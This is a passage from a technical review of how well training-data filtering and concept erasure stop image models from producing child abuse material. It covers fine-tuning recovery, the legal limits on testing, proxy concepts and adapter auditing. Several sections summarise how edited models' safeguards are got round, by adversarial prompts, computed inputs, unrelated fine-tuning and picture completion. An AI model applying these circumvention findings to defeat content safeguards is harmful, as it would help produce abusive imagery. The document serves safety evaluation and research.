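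The hundred failed attempts before fine-tuning show only that Q was at least 100. The test can't distinguish a model that will never draw the character from one that would draw it on the two-hundredth attempt. The bound is even weaker for a user who already knows the best description, because each description was tried only five times, and one that worked 45 percent of the time would fail all five about once in twenty. However, the target was easier before fine-tuning, since any picture of the character would have counted, with or without glasses.

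A cautious reading is that 200 pictures lowered Q from at least 100 to 2 in a model that had no leftover images. If a new cartoon character is a fair substitute for a filtered category, this is enough to support Creţu and colleagues' conclusion that even perfect filtering doesn't protect against fine-tuning.

The two cases are similar in some ways. The model was trained on many images of cats and cartoons but none of this character, much as a perfectly filtered model would have been trained on many images of adults but none of children. In both cases the new concept is a variation on concepts already in the training data.

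But a character has one fixed design, so 200 pictures of it all show nearly the same thing. "Child" covers every appearance from a newborn to a seventeen-year-old, and the same number of pictures would cover that range much more thinly. The fine-tuned CC3M and LAION-Face models still drew children too old after 1,000 pictures. The filter also removes playgrounds, toys and young mothers along with the children, while a model learning a new character has no such gap in its training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also trained on far more data than the CC3M and LAION-Face models, which probably made it quicker to learn anything new.

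*Opt-In Art* (2024) comes closer to removing a whole category. It describes a text-to-image model trained only on photographs, with no paintings or painting-related content. Training an adapter on a few examples of an artist's work was enough to teach the model that artist's style. In user studies and automatic tests, the adapted model did about as well as leading models trained on huge collections that include art.

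Here the missing category was at least as broad as "child", but the adapter again restored only a narrow part of it, since one artist's style is a small part of how paintings can look. The evidence for perfect filtering thus shows that a few examples can teach a model one character or one style from nothing. Teaching it a whole category may well take more. The narrow result is still the relevant one for a user who wants only a single character or style.

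### What unrelated fine-tuning brings back

The training described so far used pictures of the missing concept. Fine-tuning on something unrelated can also partly undo concept erasure, which edits a finished model.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns, nudity and Van Gogh's painting style from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, using six existing editing methods and one of their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned every edited model on four pictures of a dog, as an ordinary user might do to get pictures of a pet, and measured how often prompts for the erased concept succeeded before and after. They repeated this with three common fine-tuning techniques. The table gives some results for one of these techniques, with Q calculated from the success rates.

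| Erased concept | Editing method | Success rate before | Success rate after | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | ESD | 2% | 24% | 149 | 11 |
| Guns | UCE | 8% | 10% | 36 | 29 |
| Guns | Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | unknown | 20 |
| Guns | SHACE | 0% | 6% | unknown | 49 |
| Nudity | Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 149 | 9 |
| Nudity | ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 24 | 20 |
| Van Gogh's style | Co-Erasing | 2% | 8% | 149 | 36 |
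| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 2% | 2% | 149 | 149 |

Fine-tuning brings erased concepts back only partly, and how much depends heavily on the editing method. In a few tests, it made the concept harder to recover. For example, prompts designed to defeat the erasure of guns succeeded against ESD 47 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 24 percent afterward.

The smaller changes may be noise. The plain success rates for guns are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests that each is based on about 50 images. With that few images, a rise from 0 to 6 percent is only three images and could easily be chance, while a rise from 2 to 24 percent is unlikely to be. The rates for nudity also depend on a very inclusive detector, which counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet and armpits.

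Li and colleagues trace the concept's return to attention heads, small units in the denoising network that help relate the prompt to the image. Fine-tuning changes some heads a lot and leaves others fairly stable. After an edited model was fine-tuned, the stable heads' outputs were closer to those of the original, unedited model than the other heads' outputs were. Fine-tuning is therefore likely to undo an edit that relies on the stable heads. SHACE leaves those heads unchanged and makes its edits elsewhere. Without this restriction, the method's rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 6 percent for the full version. Tripling the length of the fine-tuning raised the full version's rate only to 8 percent.

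The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and they do not claim that the erasure would survive fine-tuning on the erased concept. They describe the lack of such a guarantee as an unsolved limitation of methods that erase concepts by editing a model's parameters.

If a model can generate guns again after fine-tuning on pictures of a dog, it must have retained the knowledge, because those pictures contain no information about guns. Fine-tuning on unrelated data could therefore test whether a concept is absent or only suppressed. A well-filtered model should remain unable to generate the concept. Creţu and colleagues didn't try this test on their models, but researchers who filter the training data of language models have.

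O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about certain hazardous areas of biology from the text they used to train language models. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a model after training.

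### Why filtered language models were harder to restore

Filtered language models also resisted recovery much better than filtered image models when the fine-tuning supplied the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on scientific text about the filtered subjects for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards generally failed within a few hundred steps.

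Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they removed only words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

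The factor of 7,000 measures how much medical knowledge the filtered model lacks, not how much further training would restore it. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline. Compared with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone machine unlearning, the model filtered by words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens, and the model filtered by documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

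That last figure contrasts with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and reported more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. The studies covered different subjects, used models of different sizes and compared filtering with different safeguards, and any of these differences could explain the gap. But the advantage of document filtering in language models may be less certain than *Deep Ignorance* alone suggests.

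Even so, 17 hours on two processors is a long way from 16 minutes on one. There are several possible explanations for the difference.

Fine-tuning in the language experiment used almost 130 times as much processor time as in the LAION-Face experiment, but the language models had also taken far more computation to train originally. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning were about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion in the original training, the same share as for the LAION-Face model. A similar proportion of fine-tuning restored the concept in one case and not in the other, so the difference is not just due to bigger models taking longer to train.

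By the same measure, both results fall far short of the standard for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 10,000 steps isn't a lot in absolute terms, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

The image filters missed 6 and 13 percent of the children, and these leftover examples may reduce the training needed to restore the concept. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels, the first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less and less difference. Yet their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11 percent of the time, and its models still took a lot of training to restore. (This comparison is rough, because an error rate over all words isn't the same as a share of missed images.) The Pokémon test is better evidence. Its model had no leftover examples and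 still learned the character from 200 pictures, so restoration can take little training even without them.

The filtered image models had an unfiltered text encoder that already represented the meaning of "child" and an unfiltered autoencoder that could already compress a child's face, so fine-tuning had to restore only what the denoising network lacked. The language models had no such unfiltered parts. When the character's name was scrambled, the model needed more extensive fine-tuning before it could combine the character with glasses, which gives some support to the idea that these parts help. It still reached about the same success rate.

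Pictures are easy to collect and need little preparation, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that for dangerous science the bottleneck may be data rather than computing. The harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost its makers over $200,000. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to misuse a model, but it can't explain the experimental results, because the researchers already had the data and still found the removed knowledge hard to restore.

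Restoring a concept required less relearning in the image experiments than in the text experiments. The image experiments counted a concept as restored once the model could produce one recognisable example of it, and every picture of a child shows most of what makes someone look like a child. A document about biology contains only a few facts out of thousands, and the biology test covered about a thousand questions on six topics. Rathi and Radford set an even broader target, the ability to predict medical articles in general.

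The last explanation seems the most likely. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the models could use a missing fact once they had it, but they lacked the whole body of facts. Conversely, the image models look less thoroughly restored when judged by a broader standard than Q, because gaps in age and confidence remain.

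O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text does not reliably make language models harder to corrupt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that need no precise knowledge. The appearance of a child fits neither group neatly. Like precise knowledge, it comes from a limited share of the training data, but a model that can already draw adults doesn't need many precise details to approximate it.

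Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could fine-tune a filtered language model on a single missing fact and count the steps until it answers correctly, or fine-tune a filtered image model until it draws children of every age as well as the baseline does. If breadth is the explanation, the language model should recover quickly and the image model slowly.

Larger models may be easier to restore relative to the amount of training they originally received. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, the fine-tuning needed to match the baseline became a smaller share of the original training. The share fell with every kind of filtering they tried, though more slowly than with unlearning. If the trend continues at commercial scale, filtered models will move further from the standard for open-weight models.

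## Tests on released models and on models edited after training

Creţu and colleagues trained small models so that they could compare matched pairs. Released models are larger and people use them, but their developers rarely publish what outsiders need to measure a filter's effect. Outsiders can still test the finished models, or edit one and compare it with the original.

### Released models with filtered training data

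Alex Nichol and colleagues filtered images of people out of the training data for a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, and then couldn't prompt it to produce a person. This result is encouraging, but without a count of their attempts, it doesn't set a minimum for Q. Removing all people is also easier than removing only children, because the filter doesn't have to judge age and the model can't extrapolate from adults to children.

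Stable Diffusion 2.x is a less drastic case. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of its developer, Stability AI, telling users that an open model couldn't have both children and explicit images: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". (NSFW, "not safe for work", means explicit material.) The company kept the images of children, the opposite of Creţu and colleagues' choice. It trained the models on images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, leaving out those that software had given high scores for explicitness. Later tests that Creţu and colleagues cite found that the models could still produce explicit content.

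One likely reason is that some images remain after filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how software filters web collections, points out that LAION's classifier had failed to tag some of the illegal images that investigators later found in LAION-5B. A score cut-off also leaves in images the software rates as borderline. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025) instead points to the models' strong ability to generalise. The first explanation calls for a better detector and the second for a wider filter, but a released model's output isn't enough to distinguish between them.

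"Can still produce" also gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how far the filter raised Q.

### The missing unfiltered version

Stable Diffusion 1.x is an imperfect baseline for Stable Diffusion 2.x because the newer versions also have a different text encoder and more training data. In an invented example, the older model succeeds 40 percent of the time, while the newer one would succeed 80 percent of the time without a filter but succeeds only 20 percent of the time with it. The filter has raised Q from 2 to 14, but comparing the two released versions would show a rise from 6 to 14 and understate the filter's effect. If the newer model were worse at drawing people for some unrelated reason, the same comparison would overstate it.

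Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so few outsiders could afford to train an unfiltered twin.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues, makes an unmatched comparison of this kind. It reports that their editing method, ESD, removed more nudity than filtering the training data did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. That may well be the relevant result for someone who types ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show that editing is the stronger safeguard, because an edit can suppress a concept without removing it from the model.

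Here too, results depend on how images are judged, so two published rates of "explicit" output may differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the models. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) counted an image as inappropriate if either of two programs, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Q16 had been trained on pictures with little or no explicit nudity and did badly on explicit images, so the researchers added NudeNet, a nudity detector. They left out Stable Diffusion's own safety checker because it raised too many false alarms. They also used a narrow definition of nudity, whereas the test of erased models after fine-tuning on dog pictures used a very inclusive one.

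### Minors in images requested as adults

*Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* is the largest audit of released models. Nicolas Göller and Martin Steinebach, of the Fraunhofer institute for secure information technology in Germany, generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used models, using only prompts that specified adults, and ran age-estimation software on the results. All six models produced images that the software classified as showing minors, and the share reached 36 percent, according to ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre that announced the results.

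That 36 percent is the highest share reported, not the average. With so many images, sampling error is negligible, but the classification software's errors aren't. If the software recognises 90 percent of apparent minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults, correcting the measured 36 percent for these errors gives a true rate of about 36 percent. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of adults, the true rate is about 23 percent. The second case is plausible because age estimators mistake young adults for minors more easily than they do other adults, and generators may draw a lot of young adults.

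Even with a perfect judge, the audit would not have measured difficulty. In the security game, the user chooses a strategy to win. In the audit, the user was trying to avoid the outcome, so the rate measures how often the models produced it by accident, which is close to what Kale and colleagues call propensity. This rate matters to ordinary users because possessing such an image can be a crime in Germany even if they made it unintentionally.

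A high accidental rate in the audit implies a low Q, because someone who wants an outcome can presumably do at least as well as someone who is avoiding it. A low accidental rate would imply nothing about Q, because a model that follows instructions faithfully might also obey a user who asked for that outcome.

The audit does not test filtering either, because the six generators differ in training data, design and quality, and none has a counterpart that differs only in filtering. It would be useful to run the same procedure on such a matched pair, with harmless prompts for clothed adults. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering made the people in their images look older, which suggests that it might reduce accidental depictions of minors even where it barely slows down a determined user.

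### Success rates after concept erasure

An edited model can be compared with the same model before the edit, a matched baseline that released filtered models lack. Weng and colleagues made this comparison in M-ErasureBench. They erased ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of three methods: ESD; UCE, which uses a formula to change some of the links between prompt and image; and Receler, which trains the model against hostile prompts during the edit. For every object they generated 150 images, using five plain prompts with 30 seeds each. They then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which software had altered to get round an edit. The values of Q in the table are calculated from the published rates.

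| Model | Success rate, plain prompts | Q | Success rate, adversarial prompts | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.1% | 1 | 95.0% | 1 or 2 |
| ESD | 26.5% | 10 | 66.7% | 3 |
| UCE | 18.5% | 15 | 36.9% | 7 |
| Receler | 15.0% | 19 | 14.8% | 19 |

With plain prompts, a user needed 9 to 18 more queries after the edits, which would take up to three minutes at 10 seconds each. Filtering added about as many for images of a child wearing glasses, but the targets and judges differ too much for a real comparison.

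The conversion assumes that every query is a fresh draw from the prompts and seeds, and that the object detector's results are correct. It also leaves out the time the software spends altering a prompt, which could be considerable, so the Q of 3 for ESD does not measure the total work.

The biggest problem is the average over ten objects, because a user generally wants one in particular. After editing with Receler, the model still produced a car 51 percent of the time and a dog only 2 percent of the time, so Q was 5 for cars and 149 for dogs. Six of the ten objects had a Q of 34 or more, although the average rate gives 19. For UCE, the range runs from 6 for cars to 89 for birds. (The figure for dogs rests on three images out of 150, so the true Q could be anywhere from about 50 to 700, and three false alarms by the detector would account for it entirely.)

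Cars were the hardest object to erase with each of the three methods. Weng and colleagues suggest this is because cars vary so much in appearance. If they are right, "child" may also be hard to erase, because it covers everyone from newborns to seventeen-year-olds.

Receler was trained against attacks similar to adversarial prompts, and it appears immune to such prompts. But when Weng and colleagues replaced words with inputs computed from example pictures, the attack's success rate rose to 56 percent and Q fell to 4. This attack required access to the edited model's weights. With inputs computed on the unedited model instead, the success rate was 12.4 percent and Q was 23. The edit therefore gave much less protection against users who could download the edited model.

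In the most severe test, generation started from an encoded version of a picture that already showed the object. With full access and no text prompt, all three edited models reproduced the object more than 92 percent of the time. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits had disrupted the link between words and images without removing the concept. They may be right, but the starting point already contained much of the picture, so a model might be able to rebuild something it had never learned. Running the test on an object newer than the training data, as Creţu and colleagues did with the Pokémon character, would show whether it can.

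### Prompts that fail before any editing

The prompts in M-ErasureBench name the object outright, and the unedited model nearly always produces it. Tests of nudity and violence usually rely on looser descriptions, many of which seldom produce the concept even before the model is edited. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this by generating images from a prompt with different seeds. They defined the prompt's effectiveness as the fraction of images that showed the unwanted content. Most prompts in I2P, the collection researchers use most often for these tests, had low effectiveness on an unedited model.

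*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* notes that the toxicity of a prompt has only a limited correlation with the safety of the resulting image. Evaluators therefore can't reliably choose test prompts by their wording, and have to run them on the unedited model and count how many produce unsafe images.

Weak prompts make a safeguard look strong for the same reason that a weak baseline model does. If an edit removes three-quarters of the unwanted images, Q after the edit is 12 for prompts that used to produce such images 90 percent of the time and 59 for prompts that used to produce them 20 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore compare methods by the share of unwanted images removed, 1 − n_after/n_before, which is 75 percent in both cases.

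They also made smaller sets from prompts that had worked at least four times out of five, keeping 991 of their 6,326 prompts for harmful content and 1,539 of 4,518 for nudity. Across nine methods, removal rates on the small sets closely tracked those on the full sets, with correlations of 0.977 and 0.984. Testers can therefore save a lot of computing and still rank the methods in much the same way, but individual rates can shift. One method's rate for nudity differed by almost 20 points between the two sets.

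Selecting prompts in this way lets some mediocre ones into the set by luck. A prompt that works 60 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least four times out of five. The mediocre prompts will tend to do worse on the next run even if nobody edits the model. A careful tester would generate new images from the selected prompts on the unedited model and use those for the "before" count.

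When Ren and colleagues removed Iron Man from a model and prompted it for the character watching fireworks, the fireworks disappeared as well. This matters for combined targets such as "a child wearing glasses", where an edit that made the model stop drawing the glasses would raise Q without making a child any harder to draw. Scoring the two parts separately would show when this happens. It would be worth doing for filtered models too, since filtering can damage concepts that often appear alongside the filtered one.

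### Probes that disagree

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) examined how well passing one test predicts whether an edited model will pass another. They used seven editing methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to recover each concept in several ways. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the share for unrelated concepts, where a higher figure means the editing did less damage to them.

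| Editing method | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | Computed inputs | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

A single test can be misleading. RECE's Q is 74 for plain prompts and 41 for adversarial ones, which makes it look fairly robust, but its Q is only 4 for computed inputs. The hardest test also varies by method. STEREO held up well against adversarial prompts and computed inputs, but did worst when finishing a picture that the unedited model had begun.

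In that last test, the unedited model had completed ten of the fifty steps, which contributed to each success. When it completed only five, STEREO's rate was 3.2 percent instead of 21.2. In a related test, the edited models filled in a hole in a picture of the erased concept, and the classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results, against 78 percent for the unedited model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, including the original part, so those rates are weak evidence of what the models drew in the hole. A separate measure of the hole alone is more informative.

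Another probe added extra noise during generation. It sometimes recovered a concept when the other methods had failed, but the researchers ran it several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. Its success rate is therefore per batch, and counting each batch as one image when converting the rate to Q would understate the number of images needed.

Lu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to two mechanisms. In avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept when a prompt mentions it, but leaves its knowledge of the concept in place. In removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely however the user tries to produce them. UCE mostly behaves like avoidance and gradient ascent like removal, while STEREO shows signs of both. Removal is more robust but does more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in 52 percent of images after gradient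 ascent, compared with 75 percent after UCE.

High success rates in recovering concepts from edited models are not evidence against filtering, because the original model had trained on the concept and the edit had to undo that. But the same probes would also suit filtered models. Creţu and colleagues tested their filtered models with prompts and further training, and a model that never learned a concept should also resist computed inputs and added noise. If a filtered model resisted prompts but not these, the images the filter missed had probably taught it more about the concept than the prompt tests showed.

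### What the choice of base model can reveal

The open-weight models that people choose to adapt also provide evidence of how hard it is to restore a filtered concept. People who want the concept should prefer an unfiltered model if restoring it takes real effort, but the filter shouldn't affect their choice if restoring it takes almost none.

The choices so far fit the first prediction. Creţu and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion 1.x design as popular among people who misuse image models, even though versions 2.x came later. The filtering of version 2.0 also annoyed many users who had no intention of misusing it. The Decoder reports accusations that it was censorship and restricted artistic freedom.

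But people have many other reasons to stay with an older model. By the time version 2.0 appeared, people had already built tools, written guides and trained adapters for its predecessor, and an adapter made for one version generally doesn't work on the other. The new text encoder also changed the results of familiar prompts. Some users may have preferred the older model's pictures. A popular model also attracts more users over time, because each new adapter makes it more useful to the next person. Conversely, a filtered model with much better image quality could attract people who want the filtered concept, even if restoring it takes them hours.

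A fairer test would compare how often adapters for different subjects use a filtered base. If 20 percent of adapters for landscapes and buildings did, but only 5 percent of adapters for lawful adult content, the difference would point to the filter, because quality, hardware and habit affect both groups. This evidence still wouldn't be conclusive, since people who make adult content may care more about how well a model draws bodies in general, or may share tools that work with only one base.

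Even a clear result would show only that restoring the filtered concept takes some effort, not how much. If an unfiltered model is free to download, people would have reason to choose it whether restoring the concept took ten minutes or ten years. To estimate the effort from people's behaviour, researchers would have to measure how much quality people give up to avoid the filter when the unfiltered model is clearly worse.

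## Whether results on harmless stand-ins carry over to the real concept

Most measurements so far have used subjects that are legal to depict, such as cars, a cartoon character or a child in glasses. Developers who filter out images of children want to prevent CSAM, but hardly anyone is allowed to measure how hard it is to produce. Researchers therefore have to test something else and argue that the results carry over.

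### Who may test for the real concept

Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly under United States law.

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

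A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets software recognise a known image without anyone looking at it. Real CSAM may be usable in a few special cases. For example, a company may be able to convert CSAM found on its own platform into lists of numbers and train a detector on those.

The last row is the obstacle to measuring Q. Only law enforcement is allowed to generate the images, and Kale and colleagues note that it may lack the money or the expertise to test models. Hotline staff know the material well but can't query a model to see whether it produces any.

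Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions. A researcher who tested a filtered model by trying to generate CSAM could therefore commit an offence with every query, even if the model never produced such an image.

American developers therefore report that they either test proxies or avoid such tests altogether. Kale and colleagues also looked at the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, where developers usually describe safety tests, but only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported any evaluation for CSAM. Other companies may have run tests without publishing them.

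The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, could allow some direct testing. It also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs, files and services made or adapted for creating such images, so it would include adapters. According to the UK government's 2026 factsheet on the Act, the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers. But a researcher who kept an illegal adapter to study it would be at risk too.

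The law provides defences for the communications regulator Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. A safety researcher might try to rely on crime prevention, but would have to prove it in court, and that defence covers only the image-generator offence, not the separate crime of making the images.

The Act's technology testing defence would go further by letting ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The government widened the defence in the original bill to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.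 A minister promised the House of Lords in November 2025 that authorisation would be subject to "rigorous conditions" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

Direct testing may still be some way off. The law firm DWF (2026) reports that only certain provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, and in late August the image-generator offences had not yet taken effect. It is unclear whether the testing defence is in force, or whether ministers have authorised anyone to use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, and was to help the Home Office design the conditions.

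Only an authorised tester could measure a proxy and the real concept on the same model. By publishing only the ratio of the two success rates, the tester would show other researchers how far to trust the proxy without releasing any images or prompts.

### What each proxy keeps

Until someone does that, the case for a proxy depends on how closely it resembles the real concept. Researchers have used four proxies, and each reproduces a different part of the problem.

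| Proxy | Used by | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child wearing glasses | Creţu and colleagues | The concept that developers would filter, joined to one that stays in the data | Bodies, and complex changes to the picture |
| Hair colour with glasses | Kale and colleagues | Two concepts that never appear together in training | Children, and the difficulty of detecting them |
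| Apparent age alone | AISI | The boundary between children and adults | The second concept |
| Character newer than the model | Creţu and colleagues | Complete absence from the training data | The variety of a broad category |

Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. The experiment also matches the filtering Thorn recommended, since it removes images of children and leaves the other concept in.

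That shows the two are similar in structure, but not that they are equally difficult. Glasses cover a small part of the face, and a model can add them to almost any face without changing the rest of the picture. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that models may not generate both equally well. By design, all their images contain faces, many show no body, and any body shown is clothed. The tests don't cover images without faces, or particular poses, either of which may matter to offenders. The researchers call the resemblance a hypothesis and say they can't confirm it because doing so would be illegal where they work.

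The hair-colour proxy tests composition more cleanly, because the model can't have copied a combination that its training set never contained. But the portraits came with labels, whereas a developer who filters out images of children has to find those images first.

Age alone and the unknown character each test a single step. An experiment on age tests whether software can distinguish children from adults, but not whether a model combines children with other concepts. An experiment with the unknown character tests whether people can add a concept that the model lacked entirely.

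### Which way the proxy is likely to mislead

Using a child in glasses as the proxy makes filtering look worse than it is if the real concept is harder to recover, and better than it is if the real concept is easier. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions, but they are inferences, because nobody has published a measurement of the real concept for comparison.

Ordinary image collections contain children who wear glasses, and this probably makes recovery look too easy. If 2 percent of the children in CC3M wore glasses, the unfiltered model trained on about 3,200 pictures of them and the filtered model on about 200. For CSAM both numbers should be close to zero, because developers have reason to remove illegal images whether or not they filter out pictures of children, though they don't always succeed. Direct examples would lower Q for both models, but it isn't obvious whether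 they widen or narrow the gap.

Glasses are also simple, which suggests that the real concept would be harder to recover than the stand-in. Their frequency suggests the same if a developer removes most adult content as well as children. The training data would then contain few examples of either half of the real concept, but still plenty of adults in glasses.

Differences in model size could cause the opposite error. Creţu and colleagues trained small models on 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, and a commercial model trained on billions may be much better at combining concepts it learned separately. In that case, a small model's Q would overstate the difficulty on a large one, even when both are tested on the same concept, children wearing glasses.

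These errors might partly cancel, but there's no reason to think they cancel exactly. A more useful question is how large the net error would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the success rate for both CC3M models is 100 times lower on the real concept than on the proxy, so that it falls from 0.78 to 0.0078 without the filter and from 0.23 to 0.0023 with it.

| | Q, unfiltered | Q, filtered | Extra queries | Extra time at 10 seconds per query |
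|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured on the proxy | 2 | 12 | 10 | 100 seconds |
| If the real concept is 100 times harder | 383 | 1,301 | 918 | 2.6 hours |

The estimated delay rises from under two minutes to an afternoon, so the figure of about ten extra queries applies to children in glasses and shouldn't be used as an estimate for CSAM. The conclusion that the filter falls short of 20 years' protection is much more robust, because the filtered CC3M model would meet that standard only if the real concept's success rate were nearly five million times lower than the proxy's.

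The conclusion about open-weight models depends less on how hard it is to produce the concept by direct prompting, since users can fine-tune the model on examples of whatever is missing. But it still assumes that a complicated concept takes roughly as little fine-tuning as a simple one.

### What a good proxy would need

The possible errors suggest four conditions for a proxy. It should combine two concepts, only one of which the developer filters, and the combination should be absent from the training data. Each concept should be about as common and as varied as its counterpart in the real case. The unfiltered model must produce the proxy reliably, or the test can't show what the filter removed. Judges should agree on whether an image shows the proxy.

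Meeting all four at once is difficult. Hardly any collection would contain a child in a judge's wig, for example, and people would recognise one at a glance. But a small model trained on ordinary web images may not be able to draw a judge's wig on anybody, so the baseline would fail. The model can certainly draw beards, but raters would take a child with a beard for an adult.

Another option is to keep the glasses but delete the remaining pictures of children wearing them. The detector missed these children, so researchers could use a wide margin and delete every picture of a person in glasses who looks younger than, say, 30. Age estimators work best when the face is visible, as it usually is when glasses are. The margin would catch most of the children whose ages the software overestimates, and would leave many older people in glasses. If the resulting model could still generate children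 in glasses, that would be much stronger evidence of composition.

Using several dissimilar proxies would also help. If a filter multiplied Q by about three for glasses, hats and musical instruments alike, it would be reasonable to expect a similar factor for a concept that nobody can test. If the factor ranged from 3 to 300, no single proxy could reliably predict the factor for that concept.

### Examining an adapter by its response to noise

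All these tests generate images. Examining the model's internal numbers instead requires no images, so it needs no harmless stand-in. Researchers have done this for adapters, and the platforms that host adapters need a method like it. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that one platform, CivitAI, gained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month, far too many to check by generating and reviewing images, even where that is legal.

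Their method, Gaussian probing, measures how an adapter changes the model's calculations. The auditor adds the adapter to its base model, feeds the denoising network random noise without a descriptive prompt, and runs it for T steps. At each step, software records the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network, at one or more chosen layers. It averages them over the steps and then over m different samples of noise:

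Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ).

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is the j-th sample of noise, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of activations at step t. The result is a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the adapter's size. The autoencoder never turns anything into an image. A simple classifier then learns from adapters of known kinds to tell the lists apart.

The method rests on an approximation. If the weight changes are small, the activations shift by roughly J × Δ, where J describes how sensitive the activations are to each weight. Two adapters trained on similar subjects should push the activations in similar directions, even if their makers used different settings. Random noise suits the purpose because it is the model's normal starting point and carries no information about how anyone trained the adapter. (Choosing the noise to separate the classes more sharply might work better. Suriyakumar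 and colleagues decided against it because optimised noise might lead the model towards CSAM, and the search itself might count as intent to generate it.)

They first tested the method on adapters they had trained themselves, about 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content. A rival classifier that used the raw weights sometimes did better on adapters from unfamiliar datasets. But it could also distinguish between ordinary datasets, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of particular datasets as well as their subject.

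A test on public adapters from CivitAI showed that the raw-weight classifier relied partly on the overall size of the weight changes. The classifier and Gaussian probing both began with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random adapter of the target kind above a random adapter of another kind, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers rescaled the weight changes to remove differences in overall size, the raw-weight classifier fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.94.

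### The test on real illegal adapters

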